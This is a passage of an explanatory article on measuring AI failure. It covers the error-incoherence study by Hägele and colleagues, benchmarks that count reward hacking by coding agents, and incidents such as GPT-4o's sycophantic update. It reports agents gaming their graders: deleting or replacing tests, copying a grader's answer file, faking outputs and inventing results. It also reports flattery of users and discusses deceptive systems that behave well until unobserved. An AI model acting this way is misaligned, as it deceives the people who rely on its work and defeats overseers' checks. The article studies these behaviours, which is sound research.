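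Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead asked one trained model the same question repeatedly. For the main multiple-choice tests, they also changed the example questions in the prompt, so some of the variance there comes from different prompts rather than chance.

The *Brier score* is the easiest measure of error to work through. It is the sum of the squared differences between the probability an answer gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If A is right and B and C are wrong, a model that always picks B has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. Its average answer is also B, so all of this error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0.

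If the model guesses uniformly, its average answer gives each option a probability of one third. The squared bias is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.667. Each guess is as far from the average as the correct answer is, so the variance is also 0.667 and the error-incoherence is 0.5.

| Behaviour on one question | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks A, B or C at random | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
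| Always gives each option a probability of one third | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the third row is consistently unsure, which shows that a model can score 0 without having a goal. The model in the last row makes the same mistake every time it errs, yet 90 per cent of its error counts as variance. If a model picks one particular wrong option with probability *p* and is otherwise right, its error-incoherence under the Brier score is 1 − *p*, so a rarer mistake appears more random.

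Hägele and colleagues calculate error-incoherence for a set of questions by dividing the summed variance by the total error. A model that always picks the wrong answer B on a tenth of the questions and is right on the rest has 90 per cent accuracy and an error-incoherence of 0. A model that picks B a tenth of the time on every question, and is otherwise right, has the same accuracy but an error-incoherence of 0.9. So the measure depends heavily on whether a model fails on the same questions every time.

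Their main multiple-choice results use a version based on the KL divergence,

E[CE(*y*, *f*)] = D_KL(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + E[D_KL(*f̄* ‖ *f*)],

where CE is the cross-entropy error, *y* is the right answer, *f* holds the probabilities in one sampled answer, and *f̄* is their geometric average across samples, rescaled to add up to one. The first term on the right plays the part of squared bias and the second is the variance. The Brier score gave similar patterns.

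### The models and tasks

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All can write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

Two of the tests were multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA for difficult science questions and MMLU for general knowledge. A third, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real software problems that a model tries to solve by editing code and running commands. The last was a group of questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

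The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of example questions and took three answers with each. They checked that about 30 answers gave stable estimates for a whole set of questions, though not necessarily for any single question. In the main multiple-choice results, the commercial models gave a probability for every option instead of picking one, so their answers could show uncertainty.

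Each attempt at a software problem produced a list of which unit tests the code passed and failed, and the target was to pass them all. An agent's error is all bias if it fails the same test on every attempt, but much of it is variance if it fails a different test each time.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them or, in the software tests, by how many actions the models took. Error-incoherence rose with length in all the main settings. On SWE-bench, o4-mini's incoherence started higher and rose slowly, while o3-mini's started lowest and rose fastest. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models had almost the same levels of incoherence and rates of increase whatever their size, although the larger ones were more accurate. In one example, which the researchers chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between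 two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

The researchers also asked the safety questions without answer options. Because there was no single correct text from which to calculate bias, they used another model to turn each answer into a vector and measured how widely the vectors spread. The spread generally grew with the length of reasoning.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that experiments like these, which group questions by the amount of reasoning, do not settle Hägele and colleagues' conclusion. They acknowledge that questions that need more reasoning also tend to be harder. One LessWrong commenter thought this made the result trivial, since models make more mistakes on harder tasks.

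But error-incoherence does not necessarily rise as a model makes more mistakes. In the table, it falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when a model goes from being right nine times in ten to guessing at random. It rises with difficulty only if the model's errors on easy questions are unusually repeatable.

Mistakes in the answer key could make a model's errors look more consistent than they are. Suppose a model answers 94 of 100 easy questions correctly every time. On three others, it picks a particular wrong option one time in ten. It also answers the last three correctly every time, but the key marks those answers wrong. The three faulty labels add 6 units of apparent bias, while the model's real mistakes add only 0.6 units of error. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is then 8 per cent, and correcting the key raises it to 90 per cent. Hägele and colleagues assumed no labels were wrong.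 Checking the key on questions that good models consistently get "wrong" could test this assumption.

A comparison within each question avoids both problems. The researchers split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and did the same on SWE-bench using the number of actions. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was similar. Since both halves share the same question and answer key, this is the best evidence that errors are less consistent in longer runs.

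Long reasoning may not cause the inconsistency, since a model that runs into a contradiction may both reason for longer and give an unpredictable answer. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggested that a bigger budget gives a model more chances to notice and correct a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues, whom they cite, found that variance rose when they made models continue by inserting the word "Wait". The effect of extra reasoning therefore seems to depend on what makes the model reason for longer.

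### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by the length of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and on easy questions their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as size increased, so error-incoherence tended to rise, though the researchers described this trend as noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

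The abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* called this selective, because error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. One of the researchers replied that error-incoherence clearly rose with size in two of the three settings the paper highlights. However, one of these is the 2023 opinion survey, and the other is an artificial task for very small networks. In actual language models, size appears to have no consistent effect on error-incoherence.

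In the artificial task, networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function was a four-dimensional bowl,

f(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀA(*x* − *b*),

where *b* is the lowest point and the matrix A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. The networks trained on 20,000 paths down the bowl, less a tenth that the researchers held back for checking. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

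Increasing the networks' size reduced their bias much more than their variance. The researchers inferred that networks learn the right objective, here the point they act to reach, before they learn to pursue it reliably. The critic objected that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability. These networks stalled when they could no longer follow the path, which also kept their variance down. A commenter defending the paper replied that the faster fall in bias was the key result, because many arguments about AI risk depend on the assumption that systems become generally competent before they learn the right goal.

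The networks always chose the most probable next symbol, so a network that starts twice from the same point takes the same path. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points. Suppose a network always stopped nine tenths of the way to the bottom, *b*. If its starting points surrounded *b*, its endpoints would too, and their average would be close to *b*. Nearly all its error would count as variance, even though it made the same mistake every time. The result is interesting as a study of imitation, but it does not measure how much a language model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

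Hägele and colleagues also tried *ensembling*, or averaging several answers to the same question. They took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. As expected from theory, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged under the Brier score. For the random guesser in the table, averaging 32 answers would cut error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.03, but the result would still be a guess. Ensembling is also hard to use with an agent that acts in the world, because the agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

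### Why errors might be inconsistent

Hägele and colleagues give two reasons to expect inconsistent errors, though they did not test either as a mechanism. The first is that a language model is a *dynamical system*, meaning that its current state governs how it moves to the next one. Each word the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to pick the next word, so a long answer is a path through a huge space of possible states.

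An optimiser is an unusual dynamical system because it keeps moving towards better values of one fixed quantity. Hägele and colleagues say that optimisers of a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which means, roughly, that a system drawn at random would have no chance of being one. They add in their blog post that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They therefore expect that turning a model into an optimiser will take considerable effort, and that making the model larger may not make this easier.

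The critic quoted a reply by Claude Opus 4.5. According to the reply, the space of all dynamical systems is the wrong reference class because training is a directed search. Systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero in that space, yet training produces them. One of the researchers accepted the comparison and said it illustrated his point, since nearly every useful property takes hard work to obtain. He thought developers work to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance.

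That answer is reasonable, but it leaves the argument of little use for prediction. Among random systems, those that reliably pursue the right goal are as rare as those that reliably pursue a wrong one. Which kind training produces depends on what it rewards. If the reward is faulty, the developers' own effort goes into training the system to pursue a wrong goal.

The second reason is that random deviations build up over a long task unless something corrects them. This is true, but consistent deviations build up as well. Suppose each step adds a constant error *d* and an independent random error with variance σ². After *n* steps, the squared bias is *n*²*d*² and the variance is *n*σ², so error-incoherence is

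σ² / (σ² + *nd*²).

If each step adds a fixed error *d* of 0.1 and an independent random error with a standard deviation σ of 1, the random share of the expected squared error falls from 99 per cent after one step to 50 per cent after 100 steps. Accumulation alone would therefore make long failures look more consistent. The measured rise in the random share needs another explanation, perhaps that a random choice early in a run sends the later steps in quite different directions.

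Another post on LessWrong suggested three causes of harmful mistakes that the measure does not separate. An agent might lose track of an early instruction after thousands of words of other work, never look for a fact that would have revealed the danger, or have all the relevant information and weigh it wrongly. The post proposed repeating the instruction just before the decision, and separately giving the agent a chance to ask for information. Failures that persisted despite both changes would point to wrong values. The post predicted that lost instructions cause most of the rise with length, but did not test this. These causes also do not correspond to the division into bias and variance, since an agent may forget the same instruction every time.

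### The change of name

The first version of the paper called its measure "incoherence". Critics objected that readers would take this to mean confused reasoning or ineffective pursuit of goals. A team member proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, and noted that the study had not measured how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with each other. The team member also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligent systems.

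The current version of the paper mostly says "error-incoherence", though some headings still describe larger systems as "more incoherent". Hägele and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026, and the abstract on the conference page calls the effect of size "task and experiment dependent". The team made larger changes to the blog post. The original said that variance dominates on complex tasks and that scale does not imply "supercoherence". The revised post limits these claims to errors, calls the result on long tasks the most robust finding, and adds a paragraph on the framework's limitations.

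The revised paper keeps its main prediction that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, they will probably not be pursuing any stable goal. The blog post keeps its example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. Both rely on inferring from inconsistent errors that a system has no goal, and the new name does not strengthen that inference.

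### What a high ratio leaves open

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can be high even when a model rarely fails. The critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but it could still have a harmful goal. One of the researchers replied that he would still prefer such a model, because any unintended goal it pursued would probably vary across runs or over time.

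The reply is right that a large consistent error would be worse, but the table shows why a small bias is only limited reassurance. If a model sabotages one task in a thousand, always in the same way, its error-incoherence on that task is 0.999 under the Brier score. The score also ignores how much harm an error does, so a rare sabotage and a rare typo can have identical bias and variance.

Models with emergent misalignment often gave a harmful answer on some attempts at a question and a harmless one on others. Repeated sampling would count much of this harmful behaviour as variance, although a known fault in training caused it. A high ratio of variance to total error therefore does not rule out a fault in the objective.

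The critic also complained that the paper assumes away deceptive systems, which behave well until they have a reason not to. The researcher answered that such a system would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an unintended outcome. That is correct when the system acts on its goal. But in a test where it behaves well, it makes no errors to divide into bias and variance.

### One end by several routes

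An agent may also pursue one wrong goal in different ways. Whether it then counts as incoherent depends on what the researchers record. For example, the earlier program that books whichever flight pays its maker a commission may have three options. Flight A is the cheapest but pays no commission, while B and C both pay one. The program books B and C half the time each.

Suppose a program never books the right flight and instead chooses evenly between two others that pay a commission. If we score it by flight, its squared bias is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 and its variance is 0.5, so a quarter of its error looks random. This fraction is its error-incoherence. If we score it by whether the booking pays a commission, its error-incoherence is 0, because it always books a flight that pays. If it chose evenly among *n* flights that pay, its error-incoherence by flight would be (1 − 1/*n*)/2, which approaches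 0.5 as *n* grows. Under the Brier score, a program that never books the right flight always has an error-incoherence below 0.5.

Other measures give less protection against mistaking a consistent aim for random error. The spread of vectors for open-ended answers, for example, would be large for an agent that told a different lie each time to get the same password. To see the consistency, a researcher would first have to suspect that the password was the aim, then score whether the agent obtained it. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with defined targets to keep their measurements rigorous, and acknowledge that finding hidden goals needs other methods.

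A LessWrong commenter made the related objection that the best way to play rock, paper, scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look incoherent to anyone who compared its moves. The commenter who defended the paper had argued that a capable system with a wrong goal has no reason to vary its actions unless varying them is at least as good as repeating the best one. That defence is persuasive for a science question with one best answer, but weaker for an agent with many equally good routes, and weaker still if a monitor blocks any route the agent uses twice.

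Varying the situation helps with part of the problem. If the booking program pursues commissions only when nobody checks its work, a researcher can treat checked and unchecked requests as separate questions. The program is then always right on checked requests and consistently wrong on unchecked ones. But this works only if the researcher thinks to vary the checking.

### Faults in the objective

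The paper's most relevant passage for objective faults is the short one in which Hägele and colleagues split consistent error into two gaps:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

Here bias_mesa is the model's average departure from the training objective, and bias_spec is that objective's departure from what the designers intended. ("Mesa" comes from "mesa-optimiser", a term for a trained model that is itself an optimiser.) The researchers believe that the reward in their own tasks was not meaningfully misspecified. They worry that if an objective were poorly specified, bias_spec would dominate the error as models improve, because both bias_mesa and the variance should shrink towards zero.

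Suppose bias_spec is 1, bias_mesa is 2 and the variance is 4. The total error is 3² + 4 = 13, and error-incoherence is 31 per cent. If better training cuts bias_mesa to 0.1 and the variance to 0.01, the error falls to 1.22 and error-incoherence to under 1 per cent. Almost all the remaining error comes from the faulty objective. The paper's reasoning therefore implies that a more capable model trained on a wrong reward should fail more consistently, much as the larger networks in the traffic simulation did when they learned to hold cars on the slip road.

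The errors from the faulty reward and from incomplete learning are added before squaring, so they can cancel. If the faulty reward pushes behaviour too far in one direction and incomplete learning leaves it short by the same amount, the average behaviour is exactly what the designers wanted. More training then makes the model worse, because it reduces the error that was offsetting the faulty reward.

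The researchers' statement about misspecification needs qualifying, because a sound test does not show that the rewards used in training were sound. Right answers and unit tests are good targets for measuring what a model gets wrong, but Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the commercial models on much else. The study establishes how models of that period usually failed when someone gave them a well-defined task and checked the answers against a good standard.

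So the results do not contradict the experiments in which a wrong reward produced competent misbehaviour. Hägele and colleagues say that coherent pursuit of badly chosen goals remains a problem when training has rewarded those goals, and that their findings make research on reward hacking relatively more important. They are more optimistic about goals that nobody trained for, which include those that arise from goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is correct. But their tasks were poorly suited to finding goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent looked competent until the researchers moved the coin, and a benchmark that repeats the same question 30 times makes no comparable change to the conditions.

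## Counting exploits and honest failures in agents' records

An agent that works with tools leaves a record of the commands it ran, the files it opened and the work it handed in. Researchers can search that record to see whether the agent got its score by doing the task or by interfering with the scoring, which error-incoherence does not measure.

When a score overstates an agent's real progress, the score alone doesn't show why. Suppose an agent has six faults to fix in a program. All the tests it can see pass, but three of the faults remain. The agent may have deleted the tests for those three, which would be an *exploit*, an action that takes advantage of a weakness in the scoring. Or it may have tried to fix all six, got three wrong, and passed because the tests were too simple to catch its mistakes. That would be an *honest failure*, although the score would be just as misleading.

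### Replaying a run and undoing the manipulation

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a small simulated task in which this distinction has a precise test. An agent must match a set of required orders with delivery records and then submit a report. It sees a score,

score = orders marked complete in the scope / all orders in the scope,

where the scope is the list of orders that the report covers. Two of the agent's tools are deliberately lax. One can remove orders from the scope, and the other can mark any order complete. A hidden checker calculates true progress, the share of required orders with a correct entry.

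The labelling has three steps:

1. A program repeats the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the simulator and confirms that every result and the final state match the record.
2. Just before each action, it checks for two manipulations: removing a required order that the agent has not resolved, and marking an order complete when no entry cites real evidence for it.
3. It undoes the manipulation in the final state and recalculates the score. If the score falls, the manipulation succeeded.

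Kezendirane illustrates the method with three scripted episodes, each with six required orders.

| What the agent did | Score | True progress | Score after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders, made mistakes in three, marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Matched three orders, marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Matched three orders, removed the other three from the scope | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

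Clearing the three unsupported marks in the second episode lowers its score from 6/6 to 3/6. Restoring the missing orders in the third episode lowers its score from 3/3 to 3/6. The first episode has nothing to undo, because the agent had entered some real evidence for every order.

These labels describe behaviour, and Kezendirane acknowledges that they cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion. An agent that removed three orders because it misread the instructions gets the same label as one that removed them to raise its score. Blocking the agent's usual route, here by disabling the removal tool, could help tell the two apart.

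The labels also depend on a list of manipulations written in advance. An agent can raise its score by adding easy, unrequested orders, and Kezendirane had to label this separately. Undoing one manipulation at a time can also miss a combination. Suppose an agent marks an unfinished order complete and then removes it from the scope. Undoing either step alone leaves the score at 1.0, because the other still hides the unfinished order. The procedure would label this an unsuccessful attempt, although it also records how far the score falls when both steps are undone, which would reveal the problem.

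In 60 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, Kezendirane counted 14 exploit attempts, of which 12 succeeded, along with 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. The remaining two of the 60 runs contained only failed attempts to add extra orders. Of the honest failures, 29 ended with a score above true progress. Anyone who treated an inflated score as proof of cheating would have wrongly flagged these runs, which were about twice as numerous as the exploit attempts.

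A second study used an even smaller model and an altered task. The 288 submitted runs included 162 honest failures and only 4 attempts at the listed exploits. In 160 of the honest failures, the score was below true progress because the agent had done correct work without marking it complete. Honest mistakes can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

The method needs a way to check the true result. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) use arithmetic puzzles, whose answers a program can check separately from the tests, but they point out that true rewards are often hard or impossible to compute.

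### The gap between visible and hidden tests

For larger programs, hidden tests can stand in for the true result. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests combined those features as a user would. The written specification required every combination, so a sound program should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the share of hidden tests passed from the share of visible tests passed and counted any positive gap as reward hacking.

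Two of their examples show how much that definition covers. One agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but it selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

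In the other example, agents built a database with separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. The parts worked alone but could not pass information to each other. The database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say that the failure was not deliberate. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the reward hacking they had measured came from features that failed in combination or from missed edge cases.

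Even a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision had a gap of 14.5 percentage points, though it passed a standard set of over 900 test programs. The compiler handled valid programs well but accepted invalid ones, which its developers' tests had never covered. Reward hacking in the broad sense does not require intent, so the label is defensible. But Kezendirane's objection is also fair, because using a single number for both the lookup table and the unfinished database hides the difference between them.

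Adding tests helps show what caused a gap. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agents could evidently do much of the missing work once tests checked it. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and Zhao and colleagues think the feature combinations there were simply hard to get right.

### How one rule sets the share of reward hacking

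In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a cause to each failure. They tested 13 combinations of a language model and *agent software*, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Each combination attempted each of 20 large projects five times, for a total of 1,300 attempts, with between two and ten hours for each.

The diagnosis covers 526 failures from ten of the projects, after Desai and colleagues left out crashes and unclear records. The language model GPT-5.5 read each record, named a main cause and noted any of several warning signs. A fixed rule then assigned each failure to one group.

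| Group | Failures | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Work that was wrong or did not run | 219 | 41.6 |
| Ran out of time | 165 | 31.4 |
| Reward hacking | 81 | 15.4 |
| Stopped too early | 40 | 7.6 |
| Checked its own work badly | 21 | 4.0 |

Under this rule, a failure counts as reward hacking if GPT-5.5 flagged a sign of cheating, even if it listed something else as the main cause. In one run, an agent worked on a compiler for about 500 steps, gave up on some features of the language, and began faking outputs to match the visible tests. This failure counts as reward hacking, though the agent might well have failed without cheating.

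The 15.4 per cent is therefore the share of failures in which the judge flagged cheating, which may be larger than the share that cheating caused. The figure also depends heavily on the rule that gives cheating priority over other signs. GPT-5.5 flagged some weakness in the agent's own checking in 524 of the 526 failures. If that sign had taken priority over cheating, at most two failures would have counted as reward hacking.

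The share also varied with the model and its software. Reward hacking accounted for 57 per cent of GPT-5.5's failures with an open-source program called Terminus 2, but 24 per cent with OpenAI's Codex software. Claude Opus 4.7 had no reward hacking with Anthropic's Claude Code. More than half of the 81 cases came from two projects.

Desai and colleagues separately audited all 1,300 runs. A language model gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on what the agent had done rather than what it claimed. They counted a score of 0.3 or above as an attempted exploit, and 13.8 per cent of runs met that threshold. In 132 runs (10.2 per cent), the score reached 0.85, which meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate way round the checks. The checks caught all of these submissions, so the rate of successful exploits was zero. All 132 would have looked like ordinary failures to anyone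 who saw only the runs' final scores.

Some of these exploits plainly meet the tests for purposeful behaviour. One agent had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing software across many machines, and pass at least 3,000 tests. It decided that the real work was infeasible and worked out that the grader would restore the original test files before scoring. It then hid instructions in the build process to erase the restored tests and insert 3,005 dummy ones.

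Other runs look more like degraded output. Agents often repeated the same command with the same settings, in one case 877 times in a row. With three of the five main kinds of agent software, agents succeeded less often the longer these repetitions went on.

### Exploits when an honest solution exists

Agents may cheat in SWE-Marathon partly because they can't finish the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used shorter tasks that the models usually completed, and recorded exploits separately from success. The exploits fall into six categories: using leaked answers, tampering with the scoring, skipping required steps, exploiting how the grader reads outputs, tailoring work to visible checks, and disrupting the evaluation.

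In one task, an agent had to search a large log for certain records, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's answer file and copied the answers in two commands. The submission was correct, so comparing scores on visible and hidden tests would have shown no gap. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task honestly, which shows that it had the skill.

Across 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, the share of evaluations with an exploit ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had similar success rates, 88.5 and 87.9 per cent, but exploit rates of 0 and 11.8 per cent. How often a model cheats evidently depends on more than its ability at these tasks.

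Training may explain part of the difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mainly on examples, while R1-Zero's was reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6 per cent and R1-Zero's was 13.9 per cent, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. This is good evidence that something in the later training matters, but it does not show that reinforcement learning is the cause, because the whole of the later training differed between the two models.

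Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, in which a typical honest solution took roughly twice as many commands but the opportunities to cheat were the same. Every model's exploit rate rose, including R1-Zero's, from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5's, from 0 to 1.2 per cent, though the smallest increases could be chance. Closing off opportunities to cheat, for example by moving the grader out of reach and checking each step, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate stayed at about 83 per cent.

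The models' written reasoning offers some evidence about intent. Where Thaman could read it, 72 per cent of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient or practical. In one run, R1-Zero invented plausible results for a model it had not trained and wrote that it did so because time was short. That is hard to explain as confusion. The other 28 per cent of exploits may also have been intentional, even though the reasoning did not justify them.

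Thaman also checked 50 runs that the automatic rules had flagged and 50 that they had not. The rules were right about 47 of the flagged runs, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. This suggests that few flags are false, but it is weaker evidence that the rules miss few exploits. Finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent among unflagged runs, which would nearly double the measured average.

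### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to average these figures into one rate of reward hacking, but they are shares of different things.

| Source | Rate (%) | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kezendirane | 23 | 60 runs by one small model | Either of two listed manipulations, successful or not |
| Desai and colleagues | 15.4 | 526 diagnosed failures | Any sign of cheating |
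| Desai and colleagues | 10.2 | All 1,300 runs | A deliberate bypass in the submitted work |
| Thaman | 0 to 13.9 | Evaluations of each model | Any of six kinds of exploit |

Zhao and colleagues' main result cannot go in the table because it is a difference between two pass rates, not a share of runs.

The same model can have a very low or very high rate of reward hacking depending on how a study defines it. Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix an earlier study in which they had models speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. They counted reward hacking whenever the code ran faster alone but did not speed up the larger training job that used it. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 hacked 84 per cent of the time, although it had no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks. An honest improvement that made no difference to the whole job would count as hacking in Zhao's study but not in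 Thaman's.

Other researchers use different criteria for what counts as an exploit. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts forbidden edits to tests even when the agent's answer is correct. *FrogNano* (2026) separates exploits that are present from those that could have changed the score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and reports reward hacking in 57.1 per cent of runs. This figure indicates what agents do when a shortcut is available, but not how often they meet one. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation research, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to calculate a pooled effect across incompatible outcomes.

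### The mix of failures

Comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between studies. Honest failures outnumbered exploit attempts 35 to 14 in Kezendirane's main study. In Desai and colleagues' diagnosis, 445 failures showed no signs of cheating and 81 did. Zhao and colleagues' inspection of finished programs gave a similar result. So current agents seem to fail honestly more often than they cheat, at least on long programming tasks, though any undetected exploits would narrow the difference.

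Honest failure is a broader category than degraded output. The database whose parts could not work together had a stable design fault, so the same query would produce the same errors every time. The agent that repeated a command 877 times is a better example of behaviour that no longer served any purpose.

Honest failures and exploits also change differently as models become more capable. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in more capable models, as expected if poor engineering causes most of the gap. Thaman found no such decline in exploit rates, and some of the most successful models cheated often. Better engineering should therefore remove many honest failures and leave exploits as a larger share of the remaining failures, unless developers also change the training or remove opportunities to cheat. Exploits matter more than their share of failures suggests, because reward hacking that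 training reinforces can spread to other behaviour.

A single run can also contain both an honest failure and an exploit. An agent may work honestly until the task exceeds its skill and then turn to exploiting the grader, as the compiler agent did after about 500 steps. Lack of skill is then part of the reason for the purposeful behaviour, so a label that allows only one cause is incomplete.

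## Incidents in deployed and internally tested systems

Developers discover some faults by accident, in products that millions of people use or in tests meant to measure something else, rather than in studies that count exploits, where researchers choose the tasks and can check the answers. Developers' reports rarely include a controlled comparison, but they describe faults that nobody planted, and some trace bad behaviour to a particular reward or piece of software.

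### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it pleased users at the expense of honest or sensible advice. Besides flattery, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them to act on impulse and reinforcing negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

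OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals, which score qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of recent data and the information ChatGPT stored about each user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

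A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Two changes each shift a fifth of the total weight from the main signal to approval. With either change alone, the honest answer still wins by 0.74 to 0.66, so an engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have approved both. With both changes in place, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more likely.

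OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and it did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. But the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on such measures, so the trial was poorly suited to catching answers that people liked but that were bad for them. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

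GPT‑4o's writing stayed fluent and its various faults all tended to please the user, which looks more like purposeful behaviour than degraded output. But a strong habit of agreeing would look much the same. A tester could distinguish the two using users who reward blunt criticism, because a model that aims for approval should criticise them, while a model with a habit of agreeing should keep praising them. OpenAI did not report such a test.

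The diagnosis is also tentative. OpenAI first said, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added the combined effect of the other changes to its explanation, but called this an early assessment. OpenAI did not report retraining the model with one change left out at a time, so it is hard to know how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

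### A habit of mentioning goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT‑5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. The models mostly used the words in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. It mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems during training, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company checked. The reward was supposed to encourage playful language, and mentioning these creatures evidently counted as playful, which nobody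 had intended.

The habit also spread beyond the personality that training had rewarded. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as fine-tuning examples. GPT‑5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT‑5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with the words.

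This is a systematic error that serves no goal. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the models steered conversations towards goblins or tried to get around the instruction OpenAI later added to discourage mentions of them. The spread resembles emergent misalignment in that a narrow reward changed behaviour elsewhere, but the result was a mostly harmless quirk. An occasional mention of a goblin, like other rare mistakes, would look mostly random in a test that repeats the same question.

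### When the fault is in the machinery

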